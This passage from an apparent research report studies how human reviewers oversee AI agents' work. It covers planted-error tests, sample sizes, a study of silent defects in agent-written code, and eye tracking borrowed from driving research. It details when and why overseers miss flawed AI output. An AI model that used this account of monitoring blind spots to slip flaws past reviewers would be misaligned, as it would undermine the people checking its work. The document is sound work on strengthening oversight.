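The team also has to keep planted flaws from reaching customers, for example by having software block those changes even if the reviewer approves them. Reviewers should agree beforehand to occasional planted errors, but they shouldn't know when to expect one.

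### How many people a test needs

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty about miss rates. Two misses among eight pilots is a rate of 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 65%, so the result is reasonably compatible with any true rate in that range.

A test with no misses can also be misleading. If the true miss rate is 10%, the chance that *n* people all catch the error is:

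`0.9^n`

If overseers using a display miss one planted error in ten, there is still a 43% chance that a test of eight people will find no misses. To rule out a 10% miss rate with 95% confidence, a team needs 29 results without a miss (0.9^29 = 0.047), or 46 results if the test allows one miss.

Comparing two displays takes far more people. The approximate number for each display is:

`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 – p1) + p2(1 – p2)] / (p1 – p2)²`

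Here p1 and p2 are the true miss rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

In the pooled pilot studies, pilots missed 36% of events outside the aircraft with a HUD and 27% without one. A test of first surprises gets only one result from each person, so detecting this difference would take about 414 people per display (7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0081, for 80% power at the 5% significance level). Anthropic's study of approval requests, with 1,053 testers, was large enough, but few teams could run one that big.

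Larger differences are easier to detect. About 36 people per display would be enough to tell a miss rate of 50% from one of 20%.

### Making do with fewer people

A small test can still reveal a very bad display. If six of eight reviewers approved the change that deletes the account lock, the confidence interval for the miss rate would run from 35% to 97%. The team wouldn't know the exact rate, but it would know enough to redesign the display.

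Another compromise is to give each person several planted errors. These results aren't independent, because a careful person tends to catch most of the errors and a careless one tends to miss most of them. A standard correction multiplies the number of results needed by:

`1 + (m – 1) × r`

Here m is the number of errors per person, and r is the correlation between results from the same person. With ten errors each and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the correction is 2.8. Comparing miss rates of 36% and 27% would then take about 1,159 results per display, or 116 people. But nine of every ten results would come from people who had already encountered a planted error, so the test would mostly measure how well people find errors they have some reason to expect.

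A team could also plant errors in ordinary work over a long period. Two a week would raise the share of flawed changes our reviewer sees from 2% (4 in 200) to 3% (6 in 202). It would take 15 weeks to reach 29 planted errors. If the reviewer missed six, the confidence interval for the miss rate would run from 8% to 40%. This is a useful check on one reviewer, but it doesn't show how other people would do with the same display.

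### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the work of an AI coding agent. Their 36 participants were aged 19 to 35, and most had intermediate Python skills. Each completed six short programming tasks with the agent, in two rounds of three.

In each round, the agent delivered one correct solution, one with a silent defect that passed the automated checks, and one with a visible defect that failed them and came with a comment pointing out the problem. Participants had to pass these checks before submitting their work, but were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

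In one task, the code had to add up members' charges, and the silent defect made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the code would return the full charge instead of zero.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results (39%). The researchers used logs, messages and video to trace how far each participant got.

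| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages.

In most of the failures, people did check the agent's work. In 23 tasks, they checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant. Similarly, some people who checked Magentic-UI's answers accepted an estimated price that was in plain view. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a display could show which requirements the checks haven't covered. This might help people who check too generally, but it would do less for those who misread the evidence.

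Participants were usually confident that the code met the requirements even when the defect remained, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 tasks (79%). In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for the rest. The sixteen people who fixed only one of the two silent defects rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checks, because people who generally gave higher ratings didn't spend more time or run more tests than others.

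### Time, typing and gaze

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that a longer review makes people more likely to find a defect.

They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed the defect (62%, compared with 43% when they didn't). They may have been reading or thinking, though the logs don't show whether they were. Typing speed and cursor movement didn't distinguish success from failure, so a team shouldn't treat fast typing as a sign of careful review.

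The gaze results were inconsistent. Across all tasks, people made fewer fixations a minute when they fixed the defect (147) than when they didn't (167). But the 16 people who fixed one defect and not the other made about seven more fixations a minute on the task where they succeeded, so the overall difference may reflect differences between people. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't distinguish the two outcomes either.

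### What happened after a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time, and that one success is enough to end this effect.

The evidence for this is thin. Only six people provided the 11 results, and the confidence interval for 1 in 11 runs from 0.2% to 41%, even before allowing for repeated results from the same person. People fixed about 39% of silent defects when these came before the visible one in a round. If extra care simply wore off, the rate should have returned to about 39% instead of falling to 9% (1 in 11), so the 9% is probably low partly by chance.

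More data support the change between rounds. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. One said this suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". They were no more likely to check beyond the minimum in the second round, but they chose better checks and recognised more defects.

The miss rate fell from 72% to 49%, a drop similar in size to the pilots' fall from 48% to 29% after their first unexpected event. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since participants had also become more familiar with the tasks. The first round, with one silent defect per person, is closer to a first-surprise test. The confidence interval for that round's miss rate runs from about 55% to 86%.

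Professional reviewers might do better than these participants. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. On the other hand, one task in three had a silent defect, compared with one in fifty of our reviewer's changes.

### How rarity raises the miss rate

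People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, as in the laboratory results that Kunar describes. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also appears to affect experts at work.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

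The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% of the same cancers in a later study session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed at work were found by all six readers in the study session. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of healthy cases at work and 27% in the study session, though this difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than rarity. But if the main other difference were that people try harder when patients' health depends on it, they would have missed less at work. A team testing our reviewer's display should therefore avoid a short session full of flaws. If the team measured a miss rate of 12% in such a session, it would expect the reviewer to miss about one flaw every two weeks. If the rate in ordinary work were 30%, the reviewer would miss more than one a week.

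The study also shows how to plant errors safely. All 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising an inserted case. The researchers gave the cases fictitious names and kept them out of the official records. They told a radiologist that a case was part of the study only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the same method for routine quality checks.

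The rarity of a target seems mainly to change how much evidence people want before they report it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say that one was present (g = –1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change reliably. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in reluctance, so the true average shift may be smaller.

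Inattention may also contribute to missed errors. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A reviewer whose mind wanders might benefit from shorter sessions, while one who dismisses real flaws as harmless might need to see more examples of flaws.

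### False threats in airport baggage

Airports already plant errors on a large scale. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The officer screening the bag then learns that the threat was false. The system is meant to show officers threats more often, give them feedback and measure how well they do. Under European Union rules, officers whose detection rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they resume screening.

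*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport detected 88% of the projected threats. That figure probably overstates how many real threats they would find. When 51 officers rated a sample of 600 images, they judged about a third of the projected threats to be unrealistic. Some seemed to pass through another object, and others were in places where nobody would hide a weapon, such as on top of a small purse.

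Unrealistic images were much more common for loose items in a tray (65%) than for bags (8%). Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the scores are useful for comparing officers, because officers who find more projected threats also do better on a separate certification test.

There is some evidence that the method improves detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found higher detection rates at airports with the system than at those without it. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and performance data from the system are classified.

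Becker and colleagues also ran four experiments in which people searched for letters and the researchers mixed extra targets, called probes, into the trials. In the last experiment, with 81 people, probes raised the share of ordinary targets that people found from 69% to 74%, with hardly any false alarms. Probes helped even when people received no feedback on them.

The benefit was limited to targets that resembled the probes. In one experiment, people looked for both a T and an O, but only one of the letters appeared in the probes. They got no better at finding the other letter. Eye tracking suggested that probes drew people's attention to shapes like the probed letter. If all the errors a team planted were deleted security checks, our reviewer might get better at finding those but no better at noticing that part of a task was missing.

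The probes were also very frequent. In the later experiments, the researchers added 50 to every 150 ordinary trials. At that rate, our reviewer would see about 67 planted errors a week. Two a week could measure the reviewer's performance, but would probably do little to improve it.

Other remedies have a poor record. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. Only one, giving people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped them find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. The letter searches by Becker and colleagues may have been too easy to produce many false alarms, so reviewers who get better at catching planted flaws could still start rejecting more sound code.

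Feedback can even make the effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they received feedback after every trial. Most of that feedback would have confirmed there was nothing to find. So it is probably better to tell our reviewer only about planted errors, soon after each one, than to confirm every sound change as well.

### How planted errors can mislead

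The choice of planted errors can affect the results more than the display does. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in a task about overlapping class times, where the code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back. A team would estimate a miss rate of 25% if it planted only errors like the first and 92% if it planted only errors like the second. It helps to use several kinds of error and report the result for each.

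Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors by something other than the flaw itself. For example, if one engineer writes them all, they may share a style that the agents' code doesn't have. The team can check for this by asking someone outside the test to pick out the planted errors from a mix of planted and real ones. If that person does clearly better than chance, the planted errors need to be made more like real ones.

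Scores for individual reviewers need particular caution. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends combining many results and using a large, representative set of threats. Missing one of two planted errors in a month is too little evidence that a reviewer is careless. If managers punish such misses, reviewers may also start looking for the kinds of errors the team usually plants and pay less attention to other flaws.

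A team can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. Real flaws found later through customer reports or security incidents are a good source of new kinds. The team can recreate each flaw in a different part of the code so that reviewers don't recognise it from the original incident.

Even a realistic planted error doesn't show why someone missed it. If our reviewer approves the change that deletes the account lock, the team still needs to find out whether the reviewer never looked at the deleted lines or looked at them and saw nothing wrong.

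## Measuring where overseers look

When a reviewer approves the change that deletes the account lock, an eye tracker can help show whether they looked at the deleted lines. Researchers have long studied drivers' gaze in the same way, and a US safety agency has published limits on how long a car's screen should take a driver's eyes off the road. These limits suit dashboard screens much better than HUDs, because a driver reading a HUD is already facing the road.

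### From gaze samples to glances

An eye tracker estimates where a person is looking many times a second. At 60 times a second, a one-minute recording contains 3,600 positions, which software reduces to a few measures:

- A fixation is a pause of the eyes on one spot. The software groups consecutive positions that are close together, and counts the group as a fixation if it lasts longer than a set minimum.
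- A saccade is the quick jump from one fixation to the next.
- Dwell time is how long the eyes stay within one area, such as a screen or a block of code.
- A glance is an unbroken period of looking at one area, and may include several fixations.
- Eyes-off-road time is the total length of all glances away from the road during a task.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) measures glances slightly differently. In its *Guidelines for Reducing Visual-Manual Driver Distraction*, a glance's duration is the time the eyes take to reach an area plus the dwell time there. The movement away counts as part of the next glance.

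Suppose a driver takes 0.1 seconds to look down at a screen, reads it for 1.0 seconds and looks back at the road. The driver then takes 0.1 seconds to look down again and reads for 0.8 seconds. The dwell times are 1.0 and 0.8 seconds, the glances are 1.1 and 0.9 seconds, and the eyes-off-road time is 2.0 seconds.

Researchers also set different minimum durations for a fixation, such as 100 or 200 milliseconds. A lower minimum produces more fixations from the same recording, so a team can't compare its counts with another study's unless both used the same settings.

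### The 2-second and 12-second limits

NHTSA's guidelines cover electronic devices built into cars, such as navigation and music systems, and carmakers follow them voluntarily. To test a task such as entering a destination, 24 drivers do it once in a simulator while following another car at 50 miles an hour. The task passes if at least 21 of the 24 drivers meet each of these limits:

1. No more than 15% of the driver's glances away from the road last longer than 2 seconds.
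2. The driver's glances away from the road last 2 seconds or less on average.
3. The driver's eyes-off-road time is 12 seconds or less.

If a task fails, NHTSA recommends that the car block it while someone is driving. It recommends blocking a few activities, including reading text messages, without any test.

NHTSA (2014) clarified that testers should round the 15% up to a whole number of glances. A driver who looks away two to six times may therefore have one long glance, and one who looks away seven to 13 times may have two. This rounding makes the limits looser than they sound. A driver could look away five times for half a second and once for 9.5 seconds and still meet all three limits. At 50 miles an hour, the car would travel nearly 700 feet during the long glance. A team that uses these limits should also check the longest glances.

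Carmakers can instead use an occlusion test, which needs no simulator or eye tracker. People do the task while wearing goggles that switch between clear and opaque every 1.5 seconds, which imitates looking back and forth between the screen and the road. Each person does the task five times. The task passes if at least 21 of 24 people need an average of 12 seconds or less of clear viewing, which equals eight views of 1.5 seconds. The test measures how much looking a task requires and whether people can do it in short pieces.

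The guidelines are still in use. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Distraction* (2026) describes a planned study of Android Auto and Apple CarPlay, which let drivers use phone apps on the car's screen. Up to 56 people will do tasks with the goggles, and 72 will drive on a closed track, where the researchers will also measure how quickly drivers react to important events, something neither of the guidelines' own tests measures.

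A team could adapt the goggles test to find out whether an overseer can tell, from a few short views of a dashboard that tracks several agents, which agent is stuck. The test would be less useful for code review, which requires long, uninterrupted reading.

### The crash evidence

The 2-second limit draws on the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study. Researchers put cameras and sensors in 100 cars and recorded ordinary driving for 12 to 13 months per car in 2003 and 2004. The recordings cover almost 43,000 hours and about 2 million miles. NHTSA (2013) reports that the risk of an unsafe event rose substantially when drivers looked away for more than 2 seconds out of 6.

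This is good evidence that looking away for long is dangerous, but it doesn't show that 2 seconds is safe. The study recorded only 82 crashes, including minor ones, so the analysis also relied on near-crashes. The researchers chose many young and high-mileage drivers to record more crashes and near-crashes.

Drivers also chose when to look away. Talking on a hands-free phone appeared to lower the risk, perhaps partly because people make calls when the driving is easy. The 2 seconds out of 6 can also be spread over several glances, so three glances of 0.8 seconds would exceed the limit even though each is well under 2 seconds.

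NHTSA based the 12-second limit instead on the principle that a task shouldn't distract a driver more than tuning a radio by hand. Some commenters on the draft questioned this comparison, and some objected that NHTSA hadn't shown that tasks needing more than 12 seconds were less safe. Carmakers' own 2006 guidelines allow 20 seconds.

Total time also depends on how long a task lasts. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026) tested drivers on five tasks, including conversations with Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant. Glances away from the road averaged well under 2 seconds in every task, but only three of the tasks met the 20-second limit. Many short glances can add up to more than the limit over a long task, even if the driver looks at the road for long periods between them.

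### Why the limits don't suit HUDs

The glance limits assume that a driver looks either at the display or at the road. With a HUD, both are in the same direction. NHTSA lets testers judge gaze from a video of the driver's face, where reading a HUD would look much like watching the road. So testers could record no eyes-off-road time for a driver who had read several lines of text.

Counting every glance at the HUD as time off the road would ignore what drivers can still see around and through the text. The guidelines also recommend placing important displays close to the driver's forward line of sight. The closer a display is to that line, the harder it is to tell glances at the display from glances at the road.

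The occlusion test doesn't solve this problem. The participant has no road to watch, so the test can't show what a driver would miss while reading. The same text would probably get a similar result on a HUD and on a dashboard.

Studies of driving performance don't settle the question either. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs* (de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) cites earlier research in which drivers took longer glances at HUDs than at traditional displays but controlled the car better. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) cites studies with similar benefits, although drivers in one of them completed fewer secondary tasks successfully. A limit on glance length could therefore rule out a HUD that helps people drive.

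However, drivers can control the car better and still miss hazards. Some studies had found that a display near the centre of the windscreen helped drivers stay in their lane. But De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard describe a study by Smith and colleagues in which drivers were more likely to hit a braking car ahead when the display was in the middle. NHTSA left lane keeping out of its tests because that measure has no established link to crash risk.

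### Reading text messages on a test road

De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard directly measured what drivers missed while reading a HUD. The 24 drivers, aged 19 to 44, followed another car at 35 miles an hour on a closed road with no other traffic. On some stretches, they read aloud text messages of one to three lines from the HUD.

The drivers also had to call out three things: a child-sized mannequin at the roadside, a small grey target in the same position, and the high brake light of the car ahead, which came on for about 2 seconds. Each driver had 24 of these events, for a total of 576 across all drivers. They missed 42 and responded late to 18.

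| Text on the HUD | Events | Late | Missed | Late or missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | 1 | 4 | 3.5% |
| One line | 144 | 5 | 9 | 9.7% |
| Two lines | 144 | 5 | 14 | 13.2% |
| Three lines | 144 | 7 | 15 | 15.3% |

De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard report these results as odds, the number of events detected in time divided by the number missed or detected late. The odds without text were 3.0 times those with one line of text, 4.5 times those with two lines and 5.4 times those with three. The estimate for one line is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from just over 1 to almost 9.

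The differences between one-, two- and three-line messages could be due to chance. The experimenters showed drivers a new message as soon as they finished the last, so drivers kept reading throughout the event whatever the message length. The study therefore shows that reading harms detection, but not that splitting a long message into short ones would help.

The researchers could also tell where the driver had looked in 55 of the 60 missed or late events. They counted a driver as having looked at an object if the driver's eyes stayed within the area around it for at least 100 milliseconds.

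| | Responded late | Never responded |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the object | 17 | 33 |
| Did not look at the object | 0 | 5 |

De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard classify the 33 events in the top right as inattentional blindness and the five below them as ordinary failures to look. They attribute the late responses to the text capturing the driver's attention. In 50 of the 55 cases, the driver had looked at the object, so a test that checked only whether drivers looked at hazards would have caught just five of them.

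Of the 33 cases of apparent blindness, 29 involved the brake light, which was in the same part of the view as the text. The eye tracker couldn't distinguish between a driver focusing on the text, about 3 metres away, and one focusing on the car beyond it, so some drivers may have been reading words in front of the light. This weakens the study as evidence that people miss what they are looking at, but it illustrates why gaze direction is a poor safety measure for a HUD.

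Drivers knew what to look for and had practised on the same road, so the study didn't test surprise events, which people tend to miss more often. It also didn't test the text on a dashboard, so it can't show whether the HUD was better or worse than a dashboard display. No driver completely missed the mannequin, perhaps because a child matters more than a grey target, but size could also explain this, since the mannequin was 1.2 metres tall and the target only 18 centimetres.

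People can also notice things without looking directly at them, which gaze data can miss. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard describe an eye-tracking study by Pappas and colleagues, who showed people a video of a ball game in which someone in a gorilla costume walks through. Some people looked at the gorilla without noticing it, while others noticed it without looking directly at it. A reviewer may likewise notice out of the corner of an eye that a block of lines is red, but has to look at the lines to read them.

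### Judging whether someone looked at enough

A limit on the length of each glance away from the road doesn't account for the time between glances. A driver who looks away for a second, looks back for a moment and then looks away again may never get a proper view of the road. Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström, at the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute, developed an algorithm called AttenD to deal with this.

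The AttenD algorithm gives the driver a 2-second buffer, which drains while the driver looks away from the areas relevant to driving. When the driver looks back, the buffer refills at the same rate after a delay of 0.1 seconds. Looks at the mirrors or speedometer drain it only after the first second. If the buffer reaches zero, the algorithm classes the driver as distracted.

Suppose a driver looks away three times for 1.2 seconds, with 0.6 seconds of looking at the road in between:

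| Period | Change in buffer | Buffer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First glance away | –1.2 | 0.8 |
| Back to the road | +0.5 | 1.3 |
| Second glance away | –1.2 | 0.1 |
| Back to the road | +0.5 | 0.6 |
| Third glance away | –0.6, then empty | 0 |

These glances would pass all of NHTSA's limits, but the buffer is empty halfway through the third. If the driver had looked at the road for 1.3 seconds each time, the buffer would have refilled completely.

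The 2026 study of the voice assistant also considered how long drivers looked at the road between glances away. In four of its five tasks, these looks averaged more than 6 seconds, which earlier research had found was long enough for drivers to rebuild their awareness of the road. Some of the looks could still have been much shorter, and AttenD would detect those.

AttenD has the same weakness with HUDs as the glance limits. If the tracker can't distinguish glances at the display from glances at the road, reading the HUD refills the buffer.

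Kircher and Ahlström later proposed a broader approach called minimum required attention, which counts drivers as attentive if they have taken in enough information for the situation they are in. For example, a driver turning across a cycle lane has to check for cyclists before turning, but one waiting at a red light can safely look elsewhere for a while. The analyst sets the requirements in advance, so whether a driver is judged attentive doesn't depend on whether a crash happened. Drivers can meet the requirements in different ways, including by hearing or peripheral vision, so gaze is only part of the evidence.

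This approach suits our reviewer better than a time limit. The code doesn't change while the reviewer reads the summary, so a long look at the summary does no harm if the reviewer then reads the code. For a change to the login code, the minimum might be the original request, every deleted line and the results of any tests that run those lines. The SEEV model can rank the panes by how much attention they deserve, but a minimum lists particular things the reviewer must not skip.

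AttenD's buffer is more relevant to someone watching agents live, because an agent can do damage while the overseer is looking at another. The team would have to choose a different buffer length for each kind of work, and the driving research contains no figures for this.

### Gaze during reviews of code labelled as AI-written

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. The researchers labelled certain parts as written by an AI tool, although people had written all the code. Different participants saw the same code with and without a label, so any difference in gaze came from the label, not the code.

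Participants spent more time fixating on labelled code, mostly when the code was complex. The label raised fixation time from about 25 seconds to about 40 for one 25-line section, and from about 15 seconds to about 20 for six lines of nested conditions. It made little difference for very short or simple code.

The length of participants' saccades didn't change. Khojah and colleagues use saccade length as a measure of thoroughness, since short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. They conclude that people reviewed labelled code for longer but no more thoroughly, even though many said they had been more careful with it.

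That conclusion depends on a narrow measure of thoroughness. Someone who rereads lines, or goes back to compare them with another function, may be more thorough without making shorter jumps. The label could also have drawn attention for reasons unrelated to AI, because it came with highlighting and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code.

The researchers put faults in the files but didn't score how many each person found, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped. They cite a study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. But people may look longer at a bug because they have already noticed something wrong. Gaze was also an unreliable guide to success in *Looks Fine to Me*.

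The label's effect may not carry over to our reviewer, because agents wrote all 200 changes. A label on every change wouldn't distinguish any of them, and the reviewer would probably soon ignore it.

In interviews, 12 participants said they had applied different criteria to the labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style and inconsistency, while those who trusted it less looked for errors in logic. Khojah and colleagues found no gaze pattern that clearly separated these 12 from the 20 who said they had used the same criteria throughout. A reviewer checking the style of the login change and one checking its security might therefore produce similar gaze recordings.

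Gaze was more informative about how people used the prompt. Fourteen participants said they had used it in their review. Some treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. Others read the prompt first to understand the code and looked back at it less often. Our reviewer's display puts the original request beside the code so that the reviewer can compare them, and the number of times the reviewer looks from one to the other would show whether they were doing so.

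Other studies suggest that people change where they look when they think a machine wrote the code. According to Khojah and colleagues, Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests. This shift could be risky for our reviewer, because the login change passes the tests. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) cites research by Huang and colleagues that also found reviewers behaved differently depending on who they thought had written the code.

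### A gaze test for the reviewer

Eye tracking is most useful when a team combines it with planted errors, because the team then knows which lines the reviewer needed to read. A short protocol could work as follows.

1. Before the session, define the areas that matter: the request, the agent's summary, the test results and the lines with the planted error.
2. Link gaze to lines of code instead of positions on the screen, because the code moves when the reviewer scrolls.
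3. Check the tracker by asking the reviewer to look at several known lines at the start and end. If it is often wrong by a few lines, analyse whole functions.
4. For each change, record which lines appeared on the screen, the dwell time on each area, the order of the areas and the number of switches between the request and the code.
5. After the verdict, ask the reviewer to explain what the change does.

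The team also has to decide how long a look must last to count as reading. The 100 milliseconds in the driving study may be enough to see a brake light but not to read code. In the two sections of code described above, Khojah's participants spent 1 to 2.5 seconds of fixation time per unlabelled line. If the account lock took up six lines, reading them at that pace would take 6 to 15 seconds. A reviewer who looked at them for half a second almost certainly didn't read them all.

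If the reviewer misses the deleted lock, the recording can narrow down the cause.

| Recording | Likely problem | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| The deleted lines never appeared on the screen | The reviewer didn't open or scroll to them | Open each change at its deletions |
| They appeared, but the reviewer barely looked at them | The reviewer skipped them | Mark the function and name the risk |
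| The reviewer looked for long enough to read them | The reviewer didn't understand them, dismissed the risk or was thinking about something else | Show what the login page now does after ten wrong passwords |

The first result is the most certain, because nobody can read lines that weren't on the screen. The second depends on the tracker's accuracy. Trackers also lose data, as they did for five of the 60 missed or late events in the driving study.

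The third result has several possible explanations, and gaze data can't distinguish them. The reviewer's description of the change may help. Someone who says that it "tidies up the login code" probably relied on the summary, while someone who mentions the lock but thought another file replaced it understood the lines but made a wrong judgement. A similar problem arises with radiologists, whose gaze on cancers that the AI missed changed far less than their detection rate did.

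Gaze data also won't make up for a small number of errors. If the reviewer misses six of 29 planted errors and looked properly at the flawed lines in four of those six, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 22% to 96%. The team can learn from each miss but can't tell whether most misses happen with or without a proper look at the flawed lines.

The equipment need not be expensive. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source research prototype that uses a webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer looks at and for how long. It can replay this history and show developers what they have viewed. A review tool could use such a history to point out deleted lines that the reviewer hasn't looked at. Marking only those lines would be better, because a "viewed" mark on the rest could be as falsely reassuring as a green tick.

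### The privacy cost

A tracker that takes 60 samples a second would record more than 8.6 million gaze positions for one reviewer in a 40-hour week. From these, a manager could work out when the reviewer took breaks, how fast they read and which tasks they found difficult. GAZEAIDE also saves the text on the screen, and its browser companion records conversations with AI assistants. A recording could therefore include confidential code and private messages.

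Removing names may not be enough to protect people. Khojah and colleagues didn't publish their interview transcripts and raw data because these might have identified the participants or their employers. Their participants had also agreed to a one-hour study, but an employee may find it hard to refuse a manager's request for permanent monitoring, even if the monitoring is officially voluntary.

People may also behave differently when they know their eyes are being tracked, as Khojah and colleagues acknowledge. If a company required ten seconds of gaze on every deleted line, reviewers could learn to rest their eyes there while thinking about something else. The recordings would then look better even if the miss rate stayed the same.

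A team can make gaze tracking less intrusive by using it only in occasional test sessions with volunteers. Software on the reviewer's own computer could calculate the dwell times and then delete the video, and the team could keep the results out of performance reviews. Often the team may not need a camera, because a log of which lines appeared on the screen, and for how long, is enough to identify changes that the reviewer approved without ever displaying the deleted code. The log still monitors the reviewer, but it reveals much less about them than gaze tracking does.

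## Where evidence from pilots and drivers does not carry over

Any lesson that our reviewer takes from pilots and drivers depends on four premises:

1. An AI's account stands to its work as a HUD's symbology stands to the outside scene.
2. Overseers have the same limits of attention as pilots and drivers.
3. Overseers miss errors for the same reasons that pilots miss an aircraft on the runway.
4. The remedies that help pilots also help overseers.

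The premise about attention is the safest because it concerns people in general rather than a particular display. The other premises could be false even if this one is true. A reviewer might miss the deleted account lock because they never opened the code, or because they read it and didn't understand it. Research on where to put a symbol would help little in either case.

### From aircraft to cars

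Carmakers relied on a similar argument when they borrowed the HUD from aviation, and researchers soon questioned it. In *Head-up displays and their automotive application* (1994), Ward and Parkes reviewed the research, most of which came from aircraft, and urged care in bringing HUDs into cars, citing risks such as complex backgrounds, the novelty of the display and perceptual tunnelling. Tufano's *Automotive HUDs: The Overlooked Safety Issues* (1997) warned that an image focused only a few metres ahead might distort how drivers see the size and distance of real objects, and that the display might capture their attention.

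De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard list three differences between the two settings.

| | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Mostly cloud and open sky, with little that stands out | Fast, conspicuous and often dangerous objects |
| Role of the HUD | Often a primary source of information | More likely a secondary source |
| Graphics | Typically conformal, such as a runway outline | Text and flat graphics that don't line up with the road |

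They conclude that results from aircraft don't apply directly to cars. The graphics in aircraft and car displays differ less than they seem to, since many of a pilot's symbols also stay in one place on the glass.

Several findings from aircraft nevertheless held in cars. Korentsides and colleagues cite a study in which a digital HUD speedometer helped drivers hold their speed but made them worse at staying in their lane. An altitude readout had produced the same trade-off in flight simulators. In another study, a HUD speedometer slowed drivers' responses when the car ahead braked. Conformal graphics also seem to help drivers. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite two studies in which boxes drawn around hazards made drivers less likely to miss them, though a box also shows the driver where to look.

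Other findings changed from one setting to another. The image on a car HUD typically appears only 2 to 2.5 metres away, so drivers, unlike pilots, still have to refocus to see outside. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard found that most of the events drivers looked at without noticing were in the centre of their view, although they had expected drivers to miss more at the edges, as in earlier driving research.

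The move from aircraft to cars therefore supports borrowing the general warning that people using a HUD can miss what is in front of them, but it gives less support for borrowing design rules. Driving is also closer to flying than code review is, because pilots and drivers both steer a vehicle through a scene they can see.

### Work that the reviewer has to open

A pilot reading a HUD is already facing the runway, but a reviewer reading a summary may not have the code on the screen. Before their experiment with silent defects, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described asking an agent to build something, checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the code. Another looked at little of what the agent did "unless it is not working".

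These people could miss a flaw without the kind of attention failure that HUD research describes. Drivers in the road test with text messages had usually looked at what they missed, whereas a reviewer who skips the code never looks at the flaw. A reason to open the code would help that reviewer more than a better arrangement of symbols.

A supervisor who opens the code can still miss something unexpected in it, because inattentional blindness doesn't require a see-through display. Christopher Chabris and Daniel Simons, who made the gorilla video in the 1990s, found that people missed an unexpected visitor more often when the players were transparent and overlapped. But according to De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, more than half still missed the gorilla in an ordinary film.

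### Two texts from the same source

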